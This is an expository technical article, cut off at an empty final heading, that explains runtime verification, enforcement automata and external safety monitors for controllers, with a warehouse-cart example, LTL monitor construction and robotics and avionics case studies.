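# Runtime verification, property enforcement and external safety monitoring: what each can guarantee

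## Three ways to watch a running controller

Runtime monitoring means checking a system while it operates, as opposed to testing it or proving things about it beforehand. The system's controller is the software that decides what happens next, such as a robot's control program or an AI agent, in which a language model picks the next tool to call. Engineers test controllers and sometimes verify them mathematically, but both methods leave gaps. Tests cover only the cases somebody tried, and model checking, an exhaustive search of every state that a model of the system can reach, becomes impractical when there are too many states. Masson (2019) adds in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis on robots, that a full model of an autonomous machine is usually missing or hard to build. A monitor only has to compare the run that is actually taking place with a rule.

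### Traces, safety properties and liveness properties

Each run of a system produces a trace, the sequence of events or states the system goes through. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, its last state repeats forever. They define a property as a set of such sequences, and a run satisfies the property if it belongs to the set.

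A safety property rules out some "bad thing". Formally, *P* is a safety property if every run σ that violates it has a finite beginning that is already beyond repair:

σ ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ *P*

where σᵢ stands for the first *i* states of σ. A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually, and here no finite beginning is ever beyond repair: for every finite sequence α there is a continuation β with αβ ∈ *P*.

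Leslie Lamport introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" in 1977. Lamport (2019) observes in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* that a run which violates a safety property has a shortest beginning that already violates it, so one can point to where the violation happened. A monitor needs such a point to detect a violation. The liveness requirement that a variable *x* equals 3 at some time has no such point. If *x* has not been 3 so far, it may still become 3 later, so nobody can declare the requirement broken without looking at the whole infinite run.

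"The parcel eventually arrives" is a liveness property. Adding a deadline, as in "the parcel arrives within ten minutes", makes it a safety property, because after ten minutes we know whether it was violated. The software newsletter Computer Things therefore classifies real-time requirements as safety properties. Many practical requirements mix both kinds, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Someone monitoring a mixed requirement can therefore split it and watch for violations of the safety part only.

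Safety properties in this sense are not about injury. Alpern and Schneider's examples include first-come-first-served, where the bad thing is serving somebody out of turn. Wayne, in *Safety and Liveness*, gives the example of a program that never uses more than 500 kb of memory. Safety engineers use the word differently. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems (2022)* adopts engineer Nancy Leveson's definition, "freedom from accidents (loss events)", and concludes that one can judge safety only for a whole system in its environment, never for a component alone. A robot can kill someone even when every part works as designed. For example, Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, describe a mobile robot that has no function for stopping early enough when an obstacle moves.

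Hazard analysis connects the two meanings of safety. Engineers list the ways a machine could do harm and turn each into an invariant, a condition on measurable quantities that must hold at every moment. The invariant is a safety property in the logical sense, so a monitor can check it. No monitor can determine whether keeping the invariant prevents the accident.

### The cart

Take a cart that carries boxes around a warehouse. Ten times a second its controller computes a speed command and sends it to the motor drive, the electronics that feed current to the motor until the wheels turn at the commanded speed. If no new command arrives, this particular drive holds the last one. Hazard analysis has produced one invariant: the cart must never exceed 2.0 m/s. A single moment at 2.1 breaks the rule, and no amount of slow driving afterwards mends it. (A laxer rule, which Computer Things uses as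 an example, lets a vehicle exceed the limit for a while provided it eventually slows down. That would be a liveness property.)

There are three ways to watch over the cart.

The *logger* is a few lines of code around the function that sends the speed command. They write an entry whenever the command exceeds 2.0 and do nothing else. This is runtime verification, which checks a trace against a formal property and issues a verdict. The added lines are instrumentation, which is anything that reports a system's events to a monitor.

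The *limiter* is one line in the controller, *c′* = min(*c*, 2.0), that reduces any command above 2.0 to 2.0 before it is sent. A monitor that can alter the trace is an enforcer. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) lists two minimum requirements for enforcers: soundness, which means never letting a violating trace through, and transparency, which means leaving compliant traces unchanged. The limiter meets both requirements for the rule "no command above 2.0", but for some other rules no enforcer can.

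The *brake box* is an external safety monitor, a separate device with its own processor and wheel sensor. It does not receive the controller's commands and cannot change them. It can only apply the brake, and it has to do so a little below 2.0 because braking takes time.

The logger and the limiter both work on the command *c*, but the rule applies to the actual speed *v*. Keeping *c* ≤ 2.0 ensures *v* ≤ 2.0 only if the drive follows the command and nothing else pushes the cart. Four faults show how much depends on these two conditions.

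| Fault | Logger | Limiter | Brake box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong command: the controller computes 3.0 | Records it; the cart speeds | Sends 2.0 instead | Brakes as the wheels near 2.0 |
| Faulty motor drive: command 1.5, wheels heading for 2.6 | No entry | Nothing to cut | Brakes |
| Crashed controller: the drive holds the last command, 1.8 | No entry | No longer runs | Brakes only if the speed rises |
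| Downhill slope: command 1.8, gravity adds the rest | No entry | Nothing to cut | Brakes, if the brake is strong enough |

Only the wrong command gets a response from all three. The logger responds first, before the wheels have sped up, and records the value and the time, which a programmer can use to find the bug. The limiter keeps the cart within the limit but conceals the bug unless it also writes a log. The brake box responds last. It cannot cancel the command, so the motor keeps pulling towards 3.0 against the brake, and the outcome depends on which is stronger.

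After the crash, the log stays empty, as it would with a healthy controller. The cart keeps rolling at 1.8 m/s and hits the end wall without ever breaking the speed rule, so the brake box is right not to act. According to *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols (2016)*, a crashed system would show "minimal reliability and maximal safety". That is true of a machine that shuts down when its software crashes, but not of this cart. The brake box still works after the crash, when the limiter no longer runs, so it can still act if the cart then goes too fast, for example because the program left a garbage value of 2.7 on the drive's input or because the floor begins to slope.

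### Where the arrangements differ

The arrangements differ in where the monitor gets its information, what it can change, and which faults it survives. These can vary separately, so whether the monitor is inside or outside the controller does not determine all three.

The logger and the limiter get their information from a variable inside the program, which is early and exact but shows only what the controller is about to request. The brake box measures what the wheels do. Code inside a controller can take such measurements too. Part 7 of the International Electrotechnical Commission's functional-safety standard 61508 (IEC, 2000) recommends that programs check the effect of their outputs, "preferably by direct observation of associated system state changes". A limiter that also read a wheel sensor could detect the slope and the bad drive, but the crash would still stop it from working.

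The reverse mixture also exists. Masson describes a robot monitor by Woodman and colleagues that can filter commands or stop the robot, but it gets its information about the world from the same source as the controller and so may share the controller's errors. Kane and colleagues built a passive monitor for an autonomous research vehicle that reads messages on the communication buses, the shared wiring that connects the vehicle's parts. This requires no changes to the vehicle's code, which is an advantage when the source code is unavailable or a change would void an earlier certification. On the cart, a device that read only speed commands would catch the command of 3.0 but miss the slope.

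Cassar distinguishes three roles by what the monitor can change. In runtime verification, the monitor receives events and flags violations. In runtime adaptation, it responds to what has happened, possibly after a violation, and tries to limit the consequences. In enforcement, it acts as a proxy between the program and the outside world, suppressing bad actions or inserting missing ones so that the violation never occurs. The limiter is clearly an enforcer. The brake box is harder to classify because it lets the bad command reach the drive, but if it brakes early enough, the cart never breaks the speed rule. Whether it prevents a violation or responds to one depends on whether the rule restricts commands or speed.

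A gate that only blocks or trims commands also cannot supply a missing one. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether the security kernel, a small component that guarantees the security of a larger system, could do the same for safety. Rushby concluded that such structures can rigorously guarantee that "certain faults of commission will not occur". A command of 3.0 is a fault of commission. The crashed controller's failure to order a stop before the wall is a fault of omission, so the gate has no command to block or trim. A separate device with a brake can supply the missing stop if its rules call for one, but it cannot steer around the obstacle or finish the delivery.

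A separate device's main advantage is that its monitor can survive a failure in the main software. *Runtime Instrumentation for Reactive Components (Extended Version) (2024)* explains that when monitor code runs on the same thread as the component it watches, a slow check delays the component and a faulty one may break it. A failure in the component can also stop the monitor, as the crash on the cart shows. Masson gives the example of a tour-guide robot that operated for five months with, among other protections, a monitor on separate hardware. That monitor could observe and do little, but no fault in the main software could disable it.

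A separate processor does not protect against mistakes in the requirements, however. If someone typed 3.0 instead of 2.0 into the cart's requirements, a software limiter and a brake box built from that document would both cut commands at 3.0. IEC therefore says that the external monitor should not only run on a second computer but also follow "a different specification".

### What people call these things

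The term "runtime verification" dates from a workshop in 2001, and its users disagree about what it covers. Cassar reserves it for monitors that do not change the system's behaviour. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI (2019)*, the report of a European working group on the subject, classifies runtime verification partly by where the monitor operates and whether it reacts passively or actively. Under that scheme, the logger, the limiter and the brake box all count as runtime verification.

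The terms "inline" and "outline" are part of the trouble. An inline monitor is part of the system's own code, while an outline monitor is a separate entity, which some authors count as another form of runtime verification. Masson likens outline monitors to the independent monitors used in robotics. The comparison is fair for where the monitor's code runs, but less reliable for how the monitor gets its information. According to *Runtime Instrumentation for Reactive Components (Extended Version)*, several works call a monitor "outline" even though they embed tracing code in the system to extract its events. If the controller crashes, such a monitor keeps running but receives no events.

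Masson more usefully contrasts two research communities. In runtime verification, a property defines the correct sequences of events, and an enforcer inserts, deletes or delays events to obtain one. In safety-critical control, the monitor has to keep certain state variables inside a safe envelope, and its rules mostly have the form "if the platform goes too fast, then brake". Masson also acknowledges that an independent monitor has fewer and less powerful means of detection and recovery than monitoring inside the control channel. Engineers keep the independent monitor simple and build it to a high standard so that it can serve as the last barrier when the other mechanisms have failed.

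The following sections keep to the narrower usage because it is clearer. "Runtime verification" means checking and reporting, an "enforcer" is a monitor that alters the controller's actions, and an "external safety monitor" is a separate component with its own limited means of observing and intervening.

That last component has many names. IEC calls it a safety bag, whose task is to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct" actions. On the cart, a brake box can do this task and still let a delivery go to the wrong aisle at 1.9 m/s. Fox and Das call the component a guardian agent, and others call it a safety manager or an emergency layer. "Safety kernel" has more than one meaning. Masson applies it to a design by Casimiro and colleagues that runs on a dedicated hardware board, detects violations of safety rules and can, for instance, widen the safety distance when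 a distance sensor fails. *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, which builds on Rushby's proposal, uses "kernel" for a small part of the software that alone is responsible for safe operation, and notes that Rushby's idea differs from other architectures of the same name. A kernel in that sense may share a processor with the controller, so we can't infer from the name alone that it would survive a crash.

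## Runtime verification: instrumenting a program and reaching a verdict

A programmer wrote the cart's logger by hand, which is easy when the rule is a single comparison. Rules about the order of events, such as "after every emergency stop, no drive command until a new brake test has finished", are easier to get wrong, so in runtime verification a tool usually generates the check. In the usual process, as Masson describes it, an engineer writes the property as a formula in a formal language, and the tool generates a monitor from it. Somebody then instruments the system to emit the events the property mentions. The monitor reads those events, either while the system runs (online) or afterwards from a stored log (offline), and issues a verdict.

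### Writing the property

The most common language for such properties is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. It builds on atomic propositions, statements that are either true or false at each step of a trace. For the cart, let *fast* be true at any step where the controller sends a command above 2.0 m/s. LTL then adds operators for time:

- G *p* ("always"): *p* holds now and at every later step.
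- F *p* ("eventually"): *p* holds now or at some later step.
- X *p* ("next"): *p* holds at the next step.
- *p* U *q* ("until"): *q* holds now or at some later step, and *p* holds at every step before that.

The cart's rule for commands becomes G ¬*fast*. Most real requirements are harder to formalize because they begin as prose. Kane's doctoral thesis, *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2015), gives design patterns for translating informal requirements into formulas. Schirmer (2025) showed how aviation safety documents map to monitoring for unmanned aircraft.

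### Three verdicts

An LTL formula describes infinite traces, but a monitor only ever has a finite beginning of one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with this by considering every way the trace could continue. For a finite trace *u* and a formula φ, the verdict is

- **satisfied** (⊤) if *u*σ satisfies φ for every infinite continuation σ,
- **violated** (⊥) if *u*σ violates φ for every infinite continuation σ,
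- **inconclusive** (?) otherwise.

Their example comes from C++, where a program creates its global objects before its main function starts, in an order the language does not fix. If the program starts a thread during this phase, the thread may try to use a lock that does not exist yet. The rule is therefore ¬*spawn* U *init*, which means that no thread may start until initialisation has finished. The rule is permanently satisfied if *init* comes first and permanently violated if *spawn* does. Before either event, a monitor with only two verdicts would have to report success or failure, and both would be misleading.

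Only two of the three verdicts can occur for the cart's speed rule. A single command of 3.0 is enough to show that the rule has been violated. As long as every command stays within the limit, the verdict remains "inconclusive", even after a year, because the next command could be too fast.

### Building the monitor for "no speed command above 2.0"

Bauer and colleagues give a procedure that turns any LTL formula into a monitor. On the cart's rule it goes as follows.

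1. **Take the formula and its negation.** Here φ is G ¬*fast* and ¬φ is F *fast*. The procedure needs both, because one automaton will track whether the cart can still keep the rule and the other whether it can still break it.
2. **Turn each into a Büchi automaton.** This is a state machine that reads infinite sequences and accepts a sequence if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. For φ, one accepting state *A* is enough. It loops back to itself on every slow command and has no transition for a fast one. For ¬φ we need two states. The machine stays in *B* as long as all commands are slow, moves to *C* at the first fast one, and remains in *C* whatever follows. Only *C* is accepting.
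3. **Test each state for emptiness.** The question is whether the automaton, started in that state, would accept at least one infinite sequence. All three states pass. From *A* the commands can stay slow forever, from *B* a fast one can still come, and from *C* the machine accepts everything.
4. **Convert the automata to read finite sequences.** Every state that passed the test now counts as accepting. The first machine therefore accepts exactly those beginnings that can still lead to a run that keeps the rule, and the second accepts those that can still lead to a run that breaks it.
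5. **Make both machines deterministic,** so that each event leads to exactly one state. The first machine needs an extra, non-accepting state *D* for what happens after a fast command. The second already qualifies.
6. **Run them side by side.** If the first machine rejects, the verdict is "violated". If the second rejects, it is "satisfied". If both accept, it is "inconclusive". Finally, merge any states that behave identically.

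Only two pairs of states are reachable here, and there is nothing to merge. This is what the finished monitor does with four commands:

| Command (m/s) | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | (*A*, *B*) | inconclusive |
| 1.9 | (*A*, *B*) | inconclusive |
| 3.0 | (*D*, *C*) | violated |
| 1.2 | (*D*, *C*) | violated |

In the last row, the generated monitor stays in its final state, whereas the handwritten logger makes a new entry for each excessive command. An engineer who wants to count violations with the monitor has to reset it after each one.

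Six steps are excessive for a monitor that amounts to an if-statement, but they are useful for longer formulas because the same procedure works for all of them. The procedure has also been proven to produce a monitor whose output always equals the verdict defined above. The monitor therefore reports a violation at the earliest event that makes it unavoidable.

In the worst case, the number of states in the monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length *n* of the formula, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and for some formulas no deterministic monitor can do much better. The implementation by Bauer and colleagues avoids the second exponential by skipping step 5 and instead tracking, while the system runs, the set of states that the nondeterministic machines could be in. A software package based on their work, *LTL3 Tools*, generates the state machines automatically.

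### Properties that never get a verdict

The verdict on the rule "every request is eventually granted", or G(*request* → F *grant*), is inconclusive after every finite trace, including the empty one. Any such trace could be followed by one grant and then nothing forever, which satisfies the rule because every request has been granted. It could also be followed by one more request and then nothing forever, which violates the rule because that request is never granted. The six steps therefore turn this rule into a monitor with a single state, labelled "inconclusive", and the verdict stays the same even if a request has been waiting for a week.

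Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace an "ugly prefix" if no continuation of it can produce a final verdict. The name follows the earlier terms "good prefix" and "bad prefix", for beginnings that guarantee satisfaction and violation respectively. A property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. The request rule is not monitorable, because every prefix is ugly for it.

The usual fix is to add a deadline, as in the parcel example. The monitor then needs a clock, and Bauer and colleagues extend their construction to a timed version of LTL. The extended construction is considerably more complicated, partly because timed formulas can refer to the time of events that have not happened yet.

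All safety properties are monitorable. So are all co-safety properties, those for which every satisfying run has a finite beginning that already guarantees satisfaction, such as "the parcel eventually arrives". Bauer and colleagues show that the class is larger still, using the formula

((*p* ∨ *q*) U *r*) ∨ G *p*

As long as the verdict is open, a step with *r* would make it "satisfied" and a step with none of *p*, *q* and *r* would make it "violated", so the formula is monitorable. But a run consisting only of *p* satisfies the formula, a run consisting only of *q* violates it, and the monitor outputs "inconclusive" forever on both. Monitorability means only that a verdict always remains possible, so a monitor may never reach one.

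Once a prefix is good, bad or ugly, the operator can switch the monitor off, since its output will never change. An earlier construction by Grigore Rosu and others merged good and ugly prefixes into one "never violate" state. Bauer and colleagues object that the difference matters, because after a good prefix we know the property holds, while after an ugly one we will never find out.

### What the proof covers

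The correctness proof relates a formula to a sequence of events. It guarantees that if the instrumentation reports every event the formula depends on, in the right order, the monitor's verdict is "violated" from the first event after which no continuation could satisfy the property, and not before.

This holds only for the run in progress, so a run without violations is little evidence about later runs. The guarantee also depends on the instrumentation. Suppose the cart's logger wraps the function that sends speed commands, but a maintenance routine writes directly to the motor drive. The maintenance commands then never enter the trace, and the monitor's verdict is correct only for that incomplete trace.

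The monitor also does not prevent anything, because the controller has already issued the command when the monitor reads the event "command 3.0". The proof gives no bound in seconds, because "as early as possible" refers to the position in the sequence of events. The time an event takes to reach the monitor depends on where the monitor runs.

### Inside the program or beside it

A tool can compile the generated monitor into the controller, or run it as a separate process or on a separate machine.

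| | Compiled into the controller | Running beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal variables | Can read any variable the surrounding code can read | Can read only what the controller sends out or shares |
| Overhead | Every check uses the controller's processor time | Passing events on costs time, but the check can use another processor |
| Delay before detection | The duration of the check | Transport, queueing and the check |
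| Effect on timing | Each check postpones the controller's next step | None if the monitor only listens on existing wiring, large if messages have to pass through it |

The overhead of the separate arrangement depends heavily on the traffic. Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues measured this in *ROSMonitoring* for robots that use the Robot Operating System (ROS). A ROS robot runs many small programs, called nodes, which exchange messages by publishing and subscribing to named channels, called topics.

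ROSMonitoring uses this structure to place a monitor between two nodes without editing the source code of either. Suppose a node "talker" publishes on the topic "chatter" and a node "listener" subscribes to it. The user lists the topic in a configuration file. A script then adds one line to the file that launches the talker, so that its messages go to the topic "chatter_mon" instead. The monitor subscribes to "chatter_mon", examines each message and republishes it on "chatter", where the listener receives it.

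The monitor converts each message to a common text format and sends it to a separate program, the oracle, which evaluates the property and replies with a verdict. Users can therefore choose the specification language by choosing the oracle. One of the two oracles that come with the tool accepts LTL. Depending on the configuration, the monitor either logs violations or withholds the offending messages, in which case it acts as an enforcer. If the user does not reroute messages through the monitor, the nodes stay directly connected and the monitor only listens.

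Ferrando and colleagues tried the rerouting on a simulation of NASA's Mars rover Curiosity. The rule capped the commanded speed at 10 for turns and 15 for driving straight, limits they chose by testing to keep the rover from rolling over. Because a person sent the commands, there was no publishing node to reroute, so the researchers instrumented the receiving side. The monitor discarded the commands that would have made the rover turn too fast.

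The 2020 measurements used ten nodes running on a four-core computer. Each node published on its own topic and subscribed to the other nine.

| Messages per second, all nodes | Slowdown with one monitor | Slowdown with ten monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Practically none | Practically none |
| 5,000 | About 270% | About 9% |
| 10,000 | Could not keep up | Could not keep up |

At the lowest rate, messages arrived less than a millisecond late. At 5,000 messages per second, the delay was on the order of seconds but stayed below five. The property in these tests was always satisfied and could be checked in constant time, so nearly all the overhead came from moving messages. The bottleneck was the exchange with the oracle, which handles events one at a time to preserve their order. Using ten monitors, one per topic, eases this bottleneck, but it works directly only for rules that concern a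 single topic. A rule such as "no drive command while the arm is extended" needs events from two topics in the correct order.

The cart sends only ten commands a second, so such a monitor would hardly slow it down. But if an overloaded system delayed the monitor by five seconds, a cart moving at 3.0 m/s would travel 15 metres before a monitor that only listens raised the alarm. With a monitor in the message path, the motor drive would be acting on commands that are seconds old.

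### When nobody may touch the code

Many of the systems that most need monitoring do not allow instrumentation. Pike, Wegmann and colleagues (2011) explain why this is true of aircraft in *Copilot*, a report on work for NASA. Regulators allow a catastrophic fault in a civil aircraft's electronics about once in a billion hours. Developers certify the software to a standard such as DO-178B. Adding monitoring code throughout a certified program changes its control flow and timing, so the program then needs a costly re-evaluation. Pike's employer, Galois (2011), therefore advises in a set of slides against changing the source code.

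Certified software still fails. In 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched violently after take-off from Perth because of a bug in the unit that processes its motion data. One accelerometer had failed earlier, and the unit had switched to a backup. When the backup failed too, the unit went back to the first accelerometer, whose failure it had never reported to the maintenance crew. The designers had assumed that the two accelerometers would not both be out of order at once.

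Pike and colleagues derive four constraints for monitors on such systems. The monitor must not change what the program does unless the program has violated its specification, must not make recertification onerous, must not interfere with the program's timing, and must fit within the available size, weight and power. (Some embedded processors have only a few kilobytes of memory.)

Copilot is a language for writing monitors, and it compiles to ordinary C code. A Copilot monitor reads selected variables of the running program at fixed intervals, rather than relying on the program to report events. After each reading, it updates its own values and calls an alarm function if the specification no longer holds. For example, a specification can require an engine to shut down if its temperature rises by more than 2.3 degrees within 0.2 seconds. Because each cycle does a bounded amount of work, engineers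 can calculate the monitor's worst-case running time in advance and reserve time for it in the schedule. The monitor can read internal variables without anyone inserting checks into the program, so it does not fit a simple division between monitors inside a program and monitors beside it.

Sampling can miss a violation that lasts less than the sampling interval. A monitor that reads the cart's speed command every 50 milliseconds will detect a command of 3.0 within about 50 milliseconds if the value stays in place for the usual tenth of a second. If another part of the program overwrites the value after 10 milliseconds, the monitor may miss it, but a check inside the sending function would catch it.

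Pike and colleagues applied Copilot in two avionics case studies. One concerned fault tolerance among an Edge 540 aircraft's pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. In the other, a monitor on a separate small computer checked messages in MAVLink, a protocol that drones use to communicate with ground stations.

Closed components pose a similar problem, because manufacturers increasingly build vehicles from purchased parts whose source code they never see. Kane and colleagues designed their bus monitor for such vehicles. It tracks the values on the network and derives the atomic propositions from them, so a message carrying a speed of 2.3 would make "speed above 2.0" true. The rules are written in metric temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time limits. Every reference to the future has a deadline, so each rule eventually gets a verdict, and the algorithm tries to reach it before the deadline.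 If the rule is "after a stop order, the speed command falls to zero within half a second", a zero after 0.2 seconds already settles that instance.

Kane and colleagues ran the monitor on logs from tests of the vehicle and found violations of several safety requirements. For *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Kane also replayed network logs at their original speed to an embedded version of the monitor. The replay is good evidence that a small device can keep up with the traffic on such a bus, but weaker evidence about live operation, where a monitor also has to handle whatever the recordings did not contain. In either case, a bus monitor cannot observe a value that a component computes but never transmits.

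Engineers have since added monitors to machines already in service. *Embedding runtime verification post-deployment for real-time health management of safety-critical systems* (2019) describes one for a joint of Robonaut2, NASA's humanoid robot. Its formulas describe behaviour on the robot's existing command and data bus, and the design provably does not interfere with control of the joint. The formulas also distinguish between faults that look alike from the outside, so the robot can automatically start the right corrective action.

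## Enforcement inside the controller: stopping, dropping and inserting actions

Unlike a runtime-verification monitor, an enforcer has to intercept an action after the program issues it but before it takes effect, as the cart's limiter does. Most of the theory about what enforcers can achieve comes from computer security, where the program may be hostile and the rule may be about files and messages instead of speed.

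### Halting the program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studied the simplest kind of enforcer. It runs alongside a program, checks each step just before the program takes it, and terminates the program if the step would break the rule. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work roughly like this. The enforcer has a record of the current run so far, but no information about what the program will do next or would have done with other inputs.

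Any rule enforceable this way must meet three conditions. Let *P* be the set of acceptable runs, where a run may now be finite or infinite, and let σᵢ again be the first *i* steps of σ.

1. **The rule judges each run separately.** A program complies if and only if every one of its runs is in *P*. The enforcer only ever sees one run, so it cannot apply a rule that compares several.
2. **Rejection is permanent.** If a finite run τ is not in *P*, then τβ ∉ *P* for every continuation β. The program might stop right after τ, so the enforcer cannot let τ happen in the hope that later steps will repair it.
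3. **Rejection takes finitely many steps.** If σ ∉ *P*, then σᵢ ∉ *P* for some *i*, because the enforcer has to terminate the program at some particular moment.

If a run σ is outside *P*, the enforcer rejects it after finitely many steps, so some beginning σᵢ is already outside *P*. Rejection is permanent, so σᵢβ is also outside *P* for every continuation β. This is the definition of a safety property, so an enforcer of this kind can enforce no other properties.

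Schneider illustrates the limit with an online seller. An enforcer can prevent a seller who has received a payment from doing anything else before delivering, but it cannot make the seller deliver. The seller can stop acting altogether, and terminating an idle program does not produce a delivery.

Not every safety property is enforceable. Some violations consist of events nobody can stop, such as the passing of time, so Basin and colleagues (2012) describe Schneider's conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

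### A security automaton at work

Schneider specifies rules as security automata, which are state machines that read a program's steps one by one. If the current state has a transition for the next step, the program may take the step and the automaton follows the transition. Otherwise, the enforcer halts the program.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which might keep a downloaded program from leaking what it has read. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". In "no file read", it allows every step, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. In "file read", it allows every step except *Send* and never returns to "no file read".

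| Next step | State before | State after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Send* | no file read | no file read | allowed |
| *FileRead* | no file read | file read | allowed |
| *Compute* | file read | file read | allowed |
| *Send* | file read | none | program halted |

The automaton would halt the program even if the last message contained nothing from the file, because the rule does not depend on the content of messages. It would also miss a message that left by a route nobody had classified as *Send*. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send messages, some hard to find, and that whoever writes the rule has to identify them all.

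Several such enforcers can run together, and the combination enforces all their rules. An engineer can therefore split a complicated rule into simple ones and write an automaton for each.

### Why information flow is different

Suppose a program holds a secret bit *y* and prints a bit *x*. In one run, *y* is 0 and the program prints 0. Whether this leaks the secret depends on what the program would have printed in a different run, with *y* = 1. If it would still have printed 0, the output reveals nothing about *y*. If it would have printed 1, the output reveals *y*. The observed run is the same in both cases, so no enforcer that monitors only this run can distinguish them.

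This breaks the first of the three conditions. If a rule applies to each run separately, removing runs from a compliant program can never make it non-compliant, but it can make a program violate a rule about information flow. A program that prints a random bit has four possible runs, one for each combination of *x* and *y*, and leaks nothing. If the two runs in which *x* and *y* differ are removed, the printed bit always equals the secret.

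Rules about averages have the same problem. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* list "average execution time is three seconds" among the rules that an execution monitor cannot enforce, because a single slow run is weak evidence about the average.

In practice, people enforce a stricter safety property instead. For example, the rule "no *Send* after *FileRead*" stops a program from sending out a file's contents, but it also blocks harmless messages. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the laxer one it implies. At the extreme, a rule could forbid every run, so we also need a standard for how much an enforcer may interfere.

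### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, treat an enforcer as a function *E*. Its input is the trace σ that the program tries to produce, and its output *E*(σ) is the trace that the outside world observes. The two requirements from the first section then become:

- **Soundness:** *E*(σ) ∈ *P* for every σ.
- **Transparency:** if σ ∈ *P*, then *E*(σ) ≅ σ.

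The sign ≅ means "equivalent to", and what counts as equivalent depends on the system. On many systems, closing a file twice has the same effect as closing it once, and the order in which a program opens two files makes no difference. The strictest definition requires *E*(σ) and σ to be identical. Under any definition, two equivalent traces must either both comply with the rule or both violate it.

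Each requirement is easy to meet without the other. An enforcer that suppresses everything is sound for any rule that the empty trace satisfies, and an enforcer that changes nothing is transparent for every rule. The cart's limiter meets both requirements even under the strictest choice, because it leaves any trace with no command above 2.0 unchanged.

With these definitions, Ligatti and colleagues could say exactly what halting achieves. If "equivalent" means "identical", an enforcer that can only allow a step or halt the program can soundly and transparently enforce a rule if and only if

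- the rule is a safety property,
- the empty trace satisfies it, and
- a computer can decide for any finite trace whether it complies.

The condition on the empty trace excludes only the rule that forbids everything, which leaves the enforcer with no acceptable output.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

Real enforcers can do more than halt a program. Ligatti and colleagues model the more powerful ones as edit automata. When the program attempts an action, an edit automaton can do one of two things:

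- **suppress** the action, so that it never reaches the outside world, or
- **insert** an action of its own into the output, and then consider the program's action again.

Other responses are combinations of these. The automaton allows an action by inserting a copy and suppressing the original. It halts the program by suppressing every action from then on. It replaces an action by inserting a different one and suppressing the original, as the cart's limiter does when it replaces a command of 3.0 with 2.0.

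Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, give examples where suppression or insertion alone is enough. In one, users must log in with a password, and a login without one has no lasting effect if a proper login follows. The enforcer suppresses the login without a password. If a proper login follows, the outcome is the same as before, and if none follows, nobody has logged in improperly. The other example is the San Francisco cable car, where passengers may show their ticket before or after boarding and showing it twice does no harm. Here the enforcer inserts "show ticket to the driver" before a passenger boards. (A real enforcer could hardly do that, which illustrates that insertion only works for actions the enforcer is able to perform.)

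Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018), in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, constructed a procedure that generates a suppressing enforcer from a formula, so engineers need not design such edits by hand. They proved the procedure correct for the part of their logic that expresses safety properties. One of their rules forbids a server from accepting a second request on a port before it has answered the first. An enforcer for this rule lets the first request through and drops any further ones until the server has answered.

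### Holding actions back

An edit automaton can also suppress actions and insert them later, once they turn out to be acceptable. Databases handle transactions the same way, recording the intended changes and carrying them out only when the transaction is complete.

This makes it possible to enforce rules that are not safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues call *P* an infinite renewal property if, for every infinite run σ,

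σ ∈ *P* ⇔ σᵢ ∈ *P* for infinitely many *i*

An infinite run that sometimes breaks the rule is therefore acceptable if it keeps returning to compliance, and unacceptable if it returns only finitely many times. Every safety property is also a renewal property, because every beginning of an acceptable run is acceptable, and an unacceptable run has only finitely many acceptable beginnings.

In a simplified version of the market example from the 2003 report by Ligatti and colleagues, a customer who takes *n* apples must pay for *n* apples before taking any more, and the purchase is incomplete until the customer pays. This rule is not a safety property, because a trace that ends in *take(3)* violates it, but appending *pay(3)* repairs the trace. It is not a liveness property either, because no later action can repair a trace in which *take(2)* directly follows *take(3)*.

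An enforcer that can only halt the program has no good response to *take(3)*. If it allows the action, the program may stop there and leave the apples unpaid. If it halts the program, it may have stopped a customer who was about to pay. An edit automaton can hold the action back:

| Program attempts | Held back afterwards | Released to the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| *browse* | nothing | *browse* |
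| *take(3)* | *take(3)* | nothing |
| *browse* | *take(3)*, *browse* | nothing |
| *pay(3)* | nothing | *take(3)*, *browse*, *pay(3)* |
| *take(2)* | *take(2)* | nothing |
| *leave* | *take(2)*, *leave* | nothing |

After each action, the automaton checks whether the whole trace so far complies and, if it does, releases everything it has held back. The program in the table stops without paying for the last two apples, so the market receives only the completed purchase.

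The same method works for every renewal property that the empty trace satisfies and that a computer can check on finite traces. If an infinite run is acceptable, it returns to compliance again and again, so the automaton eventually outputs every action in the original order. If the run is unacceptable, the output ends at the run's last compliant point. Ligatti and colleagues also found a corner case outside the renewal properties, in which only one acceptable continuation is left and the automaton can compute it. The automaton can then ignore the program and output that continuation itself.

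The method fails for "every file that the program opens is eventually closed" if there are two or more files. A program might open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 1 again, close file 2, open file 2 again, and so on. Each file is closed every time it is opened, so the infinite run is acceptable, but after the first step at least one file is always open. The automaton would hold back every action forever and so would not be transparent.

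### When the program needs an answer

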